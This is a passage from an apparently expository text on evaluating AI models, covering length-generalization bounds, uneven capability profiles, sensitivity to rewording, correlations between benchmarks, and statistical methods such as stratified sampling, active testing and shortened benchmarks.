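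Agreement up to some length therefore does not guarantee agreement on longer inputs, and no general formula gives a length at which it would. Mohsenvand constructed a model to defeat a given set of tests. Here, the tester knows the program's maximum size in advance and still cannot calculate what length to test up to.

The theorem concerns the worst pair of programs of each size, and many pairs differ on very short strings, so it does not show that any real model fails on long inputs. Real computers also work with limited precision, so the exponential bound may be the one that applies, although it would be far too large to use for a model with billions of parameters. Most applications also have a known maximum input length. A system's behaviour on 5,000-digit numbers doesn't matter if nobody will ask it to add numbers of more than 50 digits.

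Even within that maximum, a real test can only sample the possible inputs. The theorem lets the tester try every string up to a given length, but there are about 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of 50-digit numbers.

### When longer tests tell more

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derives bounds for narrower classes of model, transformers with one or two layers. It shows that such a model extrapolates when, for every long string, there is a short one that produces nearly the same internal behaviour. The necessary length grows with the number of distinct symbols, the size of the model's weights, the reach of any local patterns it uses, and the accuracy required. One term in the single-layer bound rises with the sixth power of the number of symbols. These are upper limits, so they can't be used to set a test length, but they suggest that a task with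 many symbols needs longer tests than one with two.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the number of strings and their length together. One of their tasks is to detect whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. Only about 1 in 335,000 random strings of 15 letters does, so a model that always answered "no" would pass almost any random test at that length. At 75 letters, the same model would fail on about 92% of random strings, because they contain the full alphabet.

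Henry and colleagues prove a general version of this for fixed-precision transformers. As such a model reads a string, it moves through a series of internal states and can never return to one it has left. On short random strings, most runs stop before reaching the later states, so they don't test what the model does there. Suppose the strings are long enough for most runs to settle. If the model and the correct procedure disagree on at most a share ε of random strings up to that length, they disagree on less than 3ε at any greater length. In experiments with ordinary training, lengthening the training strings often helped more than adding more short ones.

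The proof assumes that a fixed-precision transformer can carry out the correct procedure, and its constants are too large to give a usable number for a real model. The guarantee is also an average over random strings, so a model can meet the 3ε bound and still fail on cases that almost never occur in random strings, like the long carry chains. Longer random tests therefore cannot replace constructed ones.

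*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains much smaller, polynomial bounds by measuring strings in a compressed form, in which a run of a million a's takes up very little space. This suggests that if the strings that expose a wrong program often have short descriptions, testers should include long inputs with simple repeated structure, such as a number made entirely of 9s.

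### Far beyond the training range

Success slightly beyond the training length is weak evidence of success far beyond it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) trained looped transformers on inputs of up to 12 symbols. In one task, the input names a starting point in a network of facts and a list of relations to follow in order. One model still got every intermediate step right on inputs of 15 symbols, but on inputs of 30 it got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right.

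The extra symbols at the end of the input had disrupted the model's work on the earlier steps. When the researchers copied in the model's internal state from a run on just the first 20 symbols, accuracy on the same steps rose to 83.6%, so those steps were not too far along the chain for the model to handle. A tester who wants to know whether a model can handle a 15-step problem should therefore also place the problem inside longer inputs.

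Another task was to repeatedly multiply a number, add 1 and take the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. The same type of model extrapolated with moduli of 11, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50, but not with 19 or 29. Liang and colleagues suggest that composite moduli are easier because some multiplications erase information about earlier steps, so the model can reach the right answer without tracking all of them. With a modulus of 50, multipliers that share no factor with 50 erase nothing. If multipliers are drawn evenly from 0 to 49, about one in 24,000 chains of 11 multipliers contains only multipliers of this kind. Nobody has reported how the models do on these chains, but they would be a good test of whether a high score depends on a shortcut.

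If a commercial model's training data is secret, a practical test covers many lengths up to the longest expected in use, and some well past it. The lengths should not all be multiples of the same number, because GPT-5 did better at multiples of three. At each length, the test should include both constructed and random inputs.

Someone testing a finished model doesn't need other training runs, because the results apply to that model whatever its seed. But they may not apply to the next version, even one trained with the same recipe, so the long inputs need testing again after retraining. Supporting a claim about a training method takes several seeds, probably more than researchers usually run. If one run in five fails to extrapolate, as in the 100-digit experiment, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

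## Evidence across tasks: uneven profiles and a general factor

The experiments so far compared inputs within one task, such as short and long sums. People deciding what to use a model for often need to know whether success at one task means the model will do well at another that looks similar.

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the field experiment behind the phrase "jagged technological frontier". They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up and marketing a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. Other consultants got a business case that required them to combine spreadsheet figures with remarks from interviews. Those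 who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without AI.

The researchers deliberately chose a business case outside the frontier, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are. It also measures people working with a model, some of whom may have accepted a persuasive wrong answer they would not have reached alone.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

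An uneven model would do less harm if people could predict where it will fail, and the obvious way to predict this is by how hard a question seems. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this method on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They used sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical tasks such as changing a schedule. They used a survey to help score each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people expected to fail it.

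Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful predictor. But the models made some errors at almost every level of difficulty, even on easy questions. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. The study left out models that reason at length or use tools. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they hand-picked these examples, which therefore cannot show how often a model fails.

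Some apparent failures on easy questions are mistakes in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of models' errors on simple benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, wrong answer keys and bad questions caused most of the errors. Correcting these on one benchmark reduced the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every benchmark. Someone looking for a pocket of failures should therefore check the answer key first.

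Google DeepMind's *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) comes closer to identifying a pocket. The researchers changed well-known puzzles to make the answers trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail on the easy versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. A tester can describe this group in advance as questions that resemble a famous puzzle but differ in a decisive detail, and can write more of them.

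Other errors look isolated. According to *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 but got 127 × 82 wrong. A random sample of 1,000 pairs of numbers up to 127 would have a 6% chance of including that problem.

Models from late 2026 make far fewer slips of this sort when they can reason in writing, as Mohsenvand's multiplication tests showed. The widest remaining gaps may be in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) set 85 visual problems of 17 types, such as counting the regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 9 problems, and none in 11 of the 17 types. Claude Fable 5, which ranks high on reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved 3. Newer models may do better, but a handful of random visual problems would expose a weakness this broad.

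Detecting small, inconsistent failures requires a stricter test. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) gives models sets of closely related elementary tasks and measures whether they succeed on every variant in repeated runs. Models from several companies still fail some questions that people find straightforward.

### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans offers a mathematical picture of this unevenness. Imagine all the tasks in some field laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at points scattered along the line at random. For a task *x* between two known points *a* and *b*, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off its estimate. The true answers wander like a random walk, so the expected squared error is

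(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*).

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length *X* is *X*/6, so longer gaps are worse.

The user doesn't know where the gaps are and usually sees only an overall score. Gans compares the AI to a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance lies on the long spans, so the average span length weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the known points are completely random, a typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark that gave every gap equal weight would therefore show only half the error that users experience.

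In this picture, a larger model has more known points. Doubling their number halves the average gap, but long gaps remain just as long relative to short ones, so Gans concludes that jaggedness survives scaling. Absolute length also matters, though. Suppose a gap is dangerous if it is more than twice as long as the original model's average gap. Under Gans's assumptions, 41% of tasks initially fall in dangerous gaps. Doubling the number of known points reduces this to 9%, and two more doublings reduce it to about 2 in a million. As models improve, a weakness that a small random sample would have caught can therefore become so rare that the sample would probably miss it.

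A user can learn where the AI is reliable by trying it on some tasks and inferring how it will do on similar ones. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes over short distances. However, Gans assumes an uneven landscape rather than measuring one. Errors in Gans's model also grow gradually with distance from a known point, so the model has no pockets with sharp edges.

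Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, considers what happens when an organisation's work differs from the benchmark. The loss in deployment exceeds the loss on the benchmark exactly when the tasks the organisation uses most are those the system handles worst. If we take the failure rate as the loss, let *fᵢ* be the failure rate on task *i*, *bᵢ* its share of the benchmark and *uᵢ* its share of the organisation's work. The difference between the two losses is then

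Σ (*uᵢ* − *bᵢ*) *fᵢ*.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of summaries and 10% of date calculations, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. The benchmark's failure rate is 6%. A company whose work is 90% date calculations and 10% summaries will see a failure rate of 9.2%, and one with the opposite mix will see 2.8%. A company's failure rate is higher than the benchmark's only if date calculations make up a larger share of its work than of the benchmark. If they made up 95% of the benchmark, its failure rate would be 9.6%, slightly higher than the first company's.

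Gans advises providers to report scores by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. These scores would show a general weakness at date calculations, but not that a model always fails on, say, dates around the end of February, if such dates make up only a small part of the category.

### The same question in other words

Models often answer a question correctly in one wording but not in another that means the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, using six benchmarks and more than 20 models, many of them small and open. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, and other models checked that the meaning stayed the same. A question's accessibility, *A*, is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly.

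A question is reliable for a model if *A* is 1, absent if *A* is 0 and brittle if *A* is between 0 and 1. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On two mathematics benchmarks and one on using software tools, between 20% and 24% were brittle.

Averages hide how these successes are distributed. If a user tries *k* random wordings, the chances that at least one succeeds and that all succeed are, averaged over the questions,

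Access@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ

Reliable@*k* = average of *A*ᵏ.

Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while another answers every question correctly in 80% of wordings. Both average 80%. With five wordings, the first model scores 80% on both Access@5 (at least one correct answer) and Reliable@5 (all five correct). The second scores 99.97% on Access@5 but only 33% on Reliable@5, so it suits a user who can check answers and retry, but it would be a poor choice for unattended work. Among 118 real pairs of models with average accessibility within two points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 gave opposite rankings in 53%.

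Random variation between runs explains only part of the brittleness. When Qwen3-8B answered the same TruthfulQA question twice in the same wording, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time. With two different wordings, this rose to 17.2%. Rewording had a larger effect than rerunning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested this way.

Stronger models are also sensitive to wording, though less so. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 followed instructions about how many words to write 96% of the time, and followed all ten near-identical versions of such an instruction 88% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.1% and 40%. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently with a 4% chance, it would have followed all ten about 66% of the time, so its failures probably cluster on particular instructions.

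A change to a model can alter what it is good at without changing its overall score much. Turning on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by only 3 points on average, but 25% of questions became easier for them and 32% became harder. This is another reason to repeat tests on each new version.

Testing several wordings need not require more prompts. Faghih and colleagues found that asking half the questions in two wordings each generally estimated average performance about as precisely as asking all of them in one wording, and also showed how much the wording mattered. But questions that a model fails only in some wordings are not necessarily failure pockets, because those wordings may have nothing in common.

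### One factor behind many benchmarks

Although models perform unevenly across tasks, one that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others too. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

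Researchers summarise such tables of scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. If scores on different benchmarks were unrelated, no single sum would capture much. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning-effort setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found one general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a figure of 90%, but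 from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

The general factor also helps predict scores. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Zhu also notes that Ruan and colleagues used a few principal components to predict performance, including on agentic tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single capability number that predicts its benchmark scores well, but acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model. Some shortened benchmarks, covered in the next section, also rely on this predictability.

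Part of the agreement reflects progress over time. A 2026 model will beat a 2023 model on almost anything, so a table that includes both will show high correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample is too small to estimate the drop precisely. Zhu also cites an analysis by Kearns, in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. A single score is therefore less informative to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month.

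Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a dominant component, which explained about half the variance in a more varied set of benchmarks. Models scored higher on a second, much weaker component if they were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

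The general factor may reflect one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or many separate abilities that companies work to improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks they were not trained on and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. If abilities are separate, a model could be far weaker than expected from its overall score at a task that no company has worked on.

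### Whether the two findings conflict

Strong correlations between benchmarks are compatible with patchy competence, because they don't depend on which questions a model fails. Two models that each score 95% on 1,000 questions might fail the same 50 questions or have no failures in common, and their scores would be identical either way. In an extreme case, scores differ between models, but each model gets the same score on every benchmark and fails its own random selection of questions. The first component would then explain all the variance in scores but not predict which questions any model gets wrong.

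Correlations also don't measure how well models do at one task compared with another. Researchers usually rescale each benchmark so that its average across models is zero. If every model scored 80 points lower on visual puzzles than on mathematics, the rescaling would remove that gap, and the correlation could still be perfect. Models can therefore share both a strong general factor and a profile that looks very uneven to people.

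The general factor is evidence against one version of jaggedness, in which each model is good at its own arbitrary set of tasks. When models differ widely in overall ability, their average scores are a good guide to which will do better on a broad new benchmark.

Evidence on whether models fail the same questions is mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared models with people on 160 problems. The share of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday problem could make both people and models go wrong, and the errors were very consistent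 across 46 open models.

Elsewhere the overlap is smaller. The six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* mostly solved different problems, though they solved so few that this is weak evidence. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models commonsense traps like the one in its title, where the obvious answer overlooks the need to bring the car. The weaker open models tended to fail on the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least typical. That difference may partly reflect how often each model failed, since a model that seldom fails will share few failures with any other.

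If models mostly fail on the same questions, testers can reuse questions that earlier models got wrong. Otherwise they have to search for each model's failures separately. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) suggests that testers may also need to search again when the reasoning budget changes, since extra reasoning affected which exam questions models solved as well as how many.

### Predicting single questions

The difference between smooth and patchy competence is clearer for single questions. If a model's competence is smooth, a rating of how demanding a question is should predict well whether the model will answer it correctly, even on a new task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to make such predictions with a method called ADeLe in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or more.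 The scales cover fields of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual the question is.

Across 15 models, success fell along S-shaped curves as tasks became more demanding. This helps explain why a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Both count as tests of mathematical reasoning, but OlymMATH Hard demands much more of it.

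The researchers then trained a program to predict success from the ratings alone. They scored it by how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

This is the best evidence here that many failures follow a pattern that carries over to new tasks. But on a new benchmark, the program still ranks about one pair in four wrongly. Some of those errors may come from random failures or imprecise ratings, and others from pockets that the scales don't describe. Accurate probabilities also can't show whether failures are random or systematic, since a correct prediction of 99% success fits both equally well.

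A better test would start with several thousand questions from new tasks that the program rates as almost certain successes. The tester would rerun any failures to set aside the random ones, then write two equally demanding sets of new questions, one that shares a suspected cause of the remaining failures and one that does not. A much higher failure rate on the first set would be direct evidence of a pocket of weakness that the difficulty ratings did not capture.

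## Stratified samples and shortened benchmarks

A tester who can roughly predict where a model will fail can also measure its average score with fewer tests. This helps most when tests are expensive, such as when an expert has to grade each answer. This tester wants a precise estimate of the failure rate, whereas the partition testers described earlier wanted the best chance of finding at least one failure.

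### The stratified estimate

As before, stratum *i* holds a share *wᵢ* of the inputs, has a failure rate θᵢ and gets *nᵢ* tests. If the model fails *xᵢ* of those tests, the stratified estimate of its overall failure rate is

Σ *wᵢ* *xᵢ*/*nᵢ*.

A stratum with 5% of the inputs counts for 5% of the estimate, even if it gets half the tests. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any allocation that gives every stratum at least one test. If the strata are much larger than the samples, its variance is

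Σ *wᵢ*² θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/*nᵢ*,

and its standard error is the square root of that.

Neyman allocation minimizes this variance by setting *nᵢ* in proportion to *wᵢ*√(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)), the stratum's share times the standard deviation of a single result (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). One more test in stratum *i* lowers the variance by about *wᵢ*²θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/*nᵢ*². If that reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a test there from the other would lower the variance, so the best allocation makes the reductions equal.

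Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time on 95% of the inputs and 20% of the time on the other 5%. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1%. The table shows how precisely 1,000 tests can measure it.

| Allocation | Tests in the large stratum | Tests in the small stratum | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 950 | about 50 | 0.33 |
| Proportional | 950 | 50 | 0.30 |
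| Neyman | 600 | 400 | 0.16 |
| Even | 500 | 500 | 0.16 |
| Based on a bad guess | 50 | 950 | 0.43 |

A random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%, and Neyman allocation narrows it to 0.8% to 1.4%. Random sampling would need about 4,300 tests to be as precise. Proportional allocation helps so little because it still puts only 50 tests in the small stratum, and most of the uncertainty comes from how many of those 50 the model fails.

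### What a wrong guess costs

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates the tester is trying to measure, so the tester has to guess them first. Rough guesses are good enough here, because the standard error stays below 0.2 points with anywhere from 300 to 800 tests in the large stratum.

A very bad guess can make the estimate worse than one from random sampling. A tester who believes that the model almost never fails in the large stratum might put only 50 tests there, as in the last row of the table. About 95% of the time, the model passes all 50, and the estimate comes out near 1.0%. The apparent standard error is then only 0.06 points, so the tester sees no sign of a problem. In most of the other cases, the model fails one of the 50 tests, which adds 1.9 points to the estimate.

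A pilot run can replace the guesses, but a small pilot will often find no failures in the better strata, and an allocation based on that result would send no further tests there. One remedy is to add an imaginary failure and an imaginary success to each stratum's pilot results. With 50 pilot tests per stratum, the two estimated failure rates might then be 2% and 21%, which would send 86% of the later tests to the large stratum. The standard error for 1,000 tests allocated this way is about 0.20 percentage points, still far lower than with random sampling. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes learning the allocation during the test, by drawing plausible values for each stratum's standard deviation from the results so far.

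### Strata from predicted success

The strata in this example are convenient because they separate good inputs from bad ones. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tried to construct such strata for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They predicted the chance that CLIP would classify each image correctly, using either its own confidence or a stronger model's, and then grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata.

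The benefit of stratified sampling varied widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it needed about a tenth as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On Dmlab Frames, it saved no labels because the predictions for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped.

Proportional allocation was never worse than random sampling, in line with the theory, but Neyman allocation sometimes was. On one dataset, it put too few tests among the images that CLIP seemed almost certain to classify correctly, although the results on those images varied considerably. A failure pocket on which a model is confidently wrong would cause the same problem. Neyman allocation became reliable when the researchers used the stronger model's confidence and calibrated it against actual results, but the calibration used labels for half of each dataset, which a tester with a small budget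 would not have. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default, which seems sensible.

Predictions can also improve an estimate from an ordinary random sample. The tester averages the predicted failure rate over all inputs, then adjusts it by the average prediction error in the sample. If the predictions average 4% over all inputs and 5% over the sample, but the model failed 6% of the sample, the tester adds one percentage point to the 4% and estimates a 5% failure rate. With calibrated predictions, this method was about as precise as proportional stratification.

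### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced a method that gives each input its own probability of selection. The tester has a pool of *N* inputs without labels and can afford to label only a few. A proposal distribution selects input *i* with probability *qᵢ*, which is higher where the model's expected loss is higher. The loss is a measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. To correct for the skew, a loss of ℓᵢ counts as

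ℓᵢ/(*Nqᵢ*).

If the probabilities were exactly proportional to the losses, the estimate would equal the true average loss on every draw, and one test would be enough. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so a second model, called a surrogate, predicts them. The full method also adjusts the weights because it never selects the same input twice.

Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two of the simpler image datasets, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. When one image classifier served as its own surrogate, with its uncertainty guiding the selection, the estimates were worse than those from random sampling. A model's uncertainty is low on its confident mistakes, so they look like inputs it gets right. A random forest, which is simpler and takes less compute, worked much better as that classifier's surrogate because it made different mistakes.

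The weights can also magnify a surrogate's errors. If the surrogate gives an input the model fails on a hundredth of the average selection probability, the tester will rarely select that input, but if it is selected, the failure counts a hundred times as much as it would in a random sample. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every input.

The original method retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which takes a lot of compute for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and left it unchanged after that. Across four text-classification datasets, this lowered the estimation error by a median of 32%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size.

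Wrong labels made the method fail when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a model of the same size on film reviews. Of the 45 reviews where the tested model's loss was highest, 75% were mislabelled, and removing enough of the high-loss reviews fixed the problem. Mislabelled reviews produce large losses that a good surrogate does not predict. Berrada and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run, since a real tester cannot repeat the whole procedure. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

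These experiments used classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list of labels. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that straightforward adaptations of the method did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. They attributed this to the weights, which gave too much influence to inputs whose difficulty differed between the surrogate and the tested model.

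They returned to strata instead. A surrogate model that is cheap to run answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest are split into four more by how much the answers vary. The allocation approximates Neyman's, using the surrogate's consistency in place of the unknown failure rates. To keep it cautious, they add a constant that prevents any stratum from getting more than about 1.7 times as many tests per question as another.

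On four benchmarks, this approach reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%. For GPT-5.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly chosen ones. Saving those eight labels required 1,980 answers from the surrogate, which is worthwhile only if the labeling needs scarce experts.

A better allocation could not have reduced the error much further. In a comparison on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, squared error was 91% of random sampling's with proportional allocation, 84% with approximate Neyman allocation, and 83% with true Neyman allocation, which is based on the tested model's actual results. The strata limited the gain because each still contained a mixture of questions that the model passed and failed. The large gain in the worked example depends on strata that separate inputs the model handles well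 from those it handles badly much more cleanly.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines active testing with the kind of correction that Fogliato and colleagues used. A cheap model predicts the label of every input, and the tester uses the real labels to correct the estimate. In the basic version, poor predictions can make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In experiments on tabular data and images, the method estimated the loss more accurately than earlier methods and gave narrower intervals, but the experiments did not include language models. For much rarer failures, Kim and colleagues learn a skewed proposal distribution from the failures themselves, as a later section explains.

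### Inferring the questions nobody asked

In a public benchmark, every question already has an answer, and the main cost is running the model. Shortened benchmarks reduce that cost by testing a new model on a few questions and using earlier models' results to estimate how it would do on the rest.

One way to do this is item response theory, which comes from the design of school and university exams. It gives each model an ability *s* and each question a difficulty *b*. The chance that the model answers correctly is

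1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The tester first estimates *a* and *b* for every question from the earlier models' answers. The new model then answers perhaps 50 questions, which gives an estimate of *s*, and the formula predicts its chance of success on each of the others. If *a* is 1 and the question's difficulty is 2 units above the model's ability, for example, the chance is 12%. Some versions use several abilities instead of one.

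In the method from *Anchor Points* (2023), the tester groups questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, then asks the new model only the most central question in each group, called the anchor item. This does not require a formula for ability. If a group contains 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, its anchor counts for 3% of the score.

Both methods assume that success follows a few shared patterns. The correlations between benchmarks suggest that this is often roughly true, but it stops being true when a new model fails on a type of question that earlier models got right. Suppose 1% of the questions involve leap years, and a new model always gets them wrong although earlier models answered them all correctly. An item response model fitted to the earlier results would classify these questions as easy and predict that a strong model will pass them. A fixed selection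 that leaves them out would miss the weakness every time. A fresh random sample of 50 questions would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and the scores from many such samples would average out to the correct value.

*Enough is Enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that each extra question adds its full share of information only if the questions are linked solely through the model's ability. Real questions are linked in other ways too, so a tester who ignores this will overestimate how precise the test is.

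### When the inference fails

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models per benchmark. Each new model answered at most 50 questions. Most methods did well when the researchers chose the new models at random from the same collection as the earlier ones. A version of item response theory combined with anchor items reduced the average error by 30% compared with the plain average of a random sample.

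A simpler method did even better. It chose questions at random and used regression on the earlier models' records to predict the full score, which reduced the error by 37%. So most of the benefit came from using the earlier records, and choosing the questions carefully added little.

The researchers then treated the weaker models as the earlier ones and the strongest as the new ones, which is closer to what happens when a company releases its best model yet. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. One exception used predictions for the unasked questions but corrected them with the new model's actual results, much like the methods of Fogliato and Ashouritaklimi and their colleagues. Its gains were modest, and it too worked less well on models unlike the earlier ones. *Anchor Points* had already reported that patterns among earlier models did not hold for some unusual models,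 and suggested using several model families. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* proposes choosing a different set of questions for each new model.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, found even less support for elaborate selection. When they kept a fifth of the questions on the 44 text benchmarks among the 70 they tested, the average error was 2.1 points for a random subset, 2.3 for a well-known shortening method called tinyBenchmarks and 6.4 for anchor items. In these comparisons, the methods could learn from only five earlier models, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied at least 63, which probably explains much of the difference in results. But the methods that learned from past results also did worse than random subsets when the new models came from other families, had a different range of scores or were more recent.

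A random subset can be unusually easy by chance. Because models tend to fail the same questions, such a subset raises all their scores together, and testing more models does not average this error away. The error distorts absolute scores more than comparisons between models on the same subset. To reduce it, Ling and colleagues draw 128 random subsets and keep the one on which five known models score closest to their averages on a larger random pool. This lowered the error on the text benchmarks from 2.1 points to 1.7.

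### What to report

A precise average can hide many of a model's weak spots. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* measured how often the model Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe responses to 5,694 prompts. The rate was 7.50% with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554.

Each stratum's failure rate, with its interval, is more informative than the average alone because readers can see where the failures are and, as Gans recommends, apply their own weights. In the worked example with Neyman allocation, the small stratum would have about 80 failures in 400 tests, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 24%.

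The large stratum's 600 tests will produce no failures about 55% of the time. The usual formula then treats the stratum's failure rate as exactly zero, which shrinks the standard error of the overall estimate from 0.16 points to about 0.10. By the rule of three, the stratum's failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, and the report should say so. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in a 2025 position paper, advise against using the usual bell-curve approximation for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

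Reporting on every stratum also requires a different allocation of tests. Measuring a failure rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 tests per stratum, however small the stratum's share of the inputs. Twenty strata would need about 2,800 tests, many of which would do little to improve the estimate of the overall average.

If failures in any one group would be harmful, readers may care most about the worst stratum. But the worst observed result tends to overstate that stratum's true failure rate, because the tester has picked it partly for its bad luck. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in each of 20 strata, and each stratum gets 50 tests. The highest observed failure rate will average about 11%. The bias is greatest with many strata, few tests in each and similar true rates. If one stratum fails 20% of the time and the others 5%, it will usually have the highest observed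 rate, and that rate will be close to the truth.

The simplest remedy is to run new tests in the stratum that looked worst and report its failure rate from only those tests. The new results are unbiased because they were not used to choose the stratum.

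## Tests built from the structure of the task

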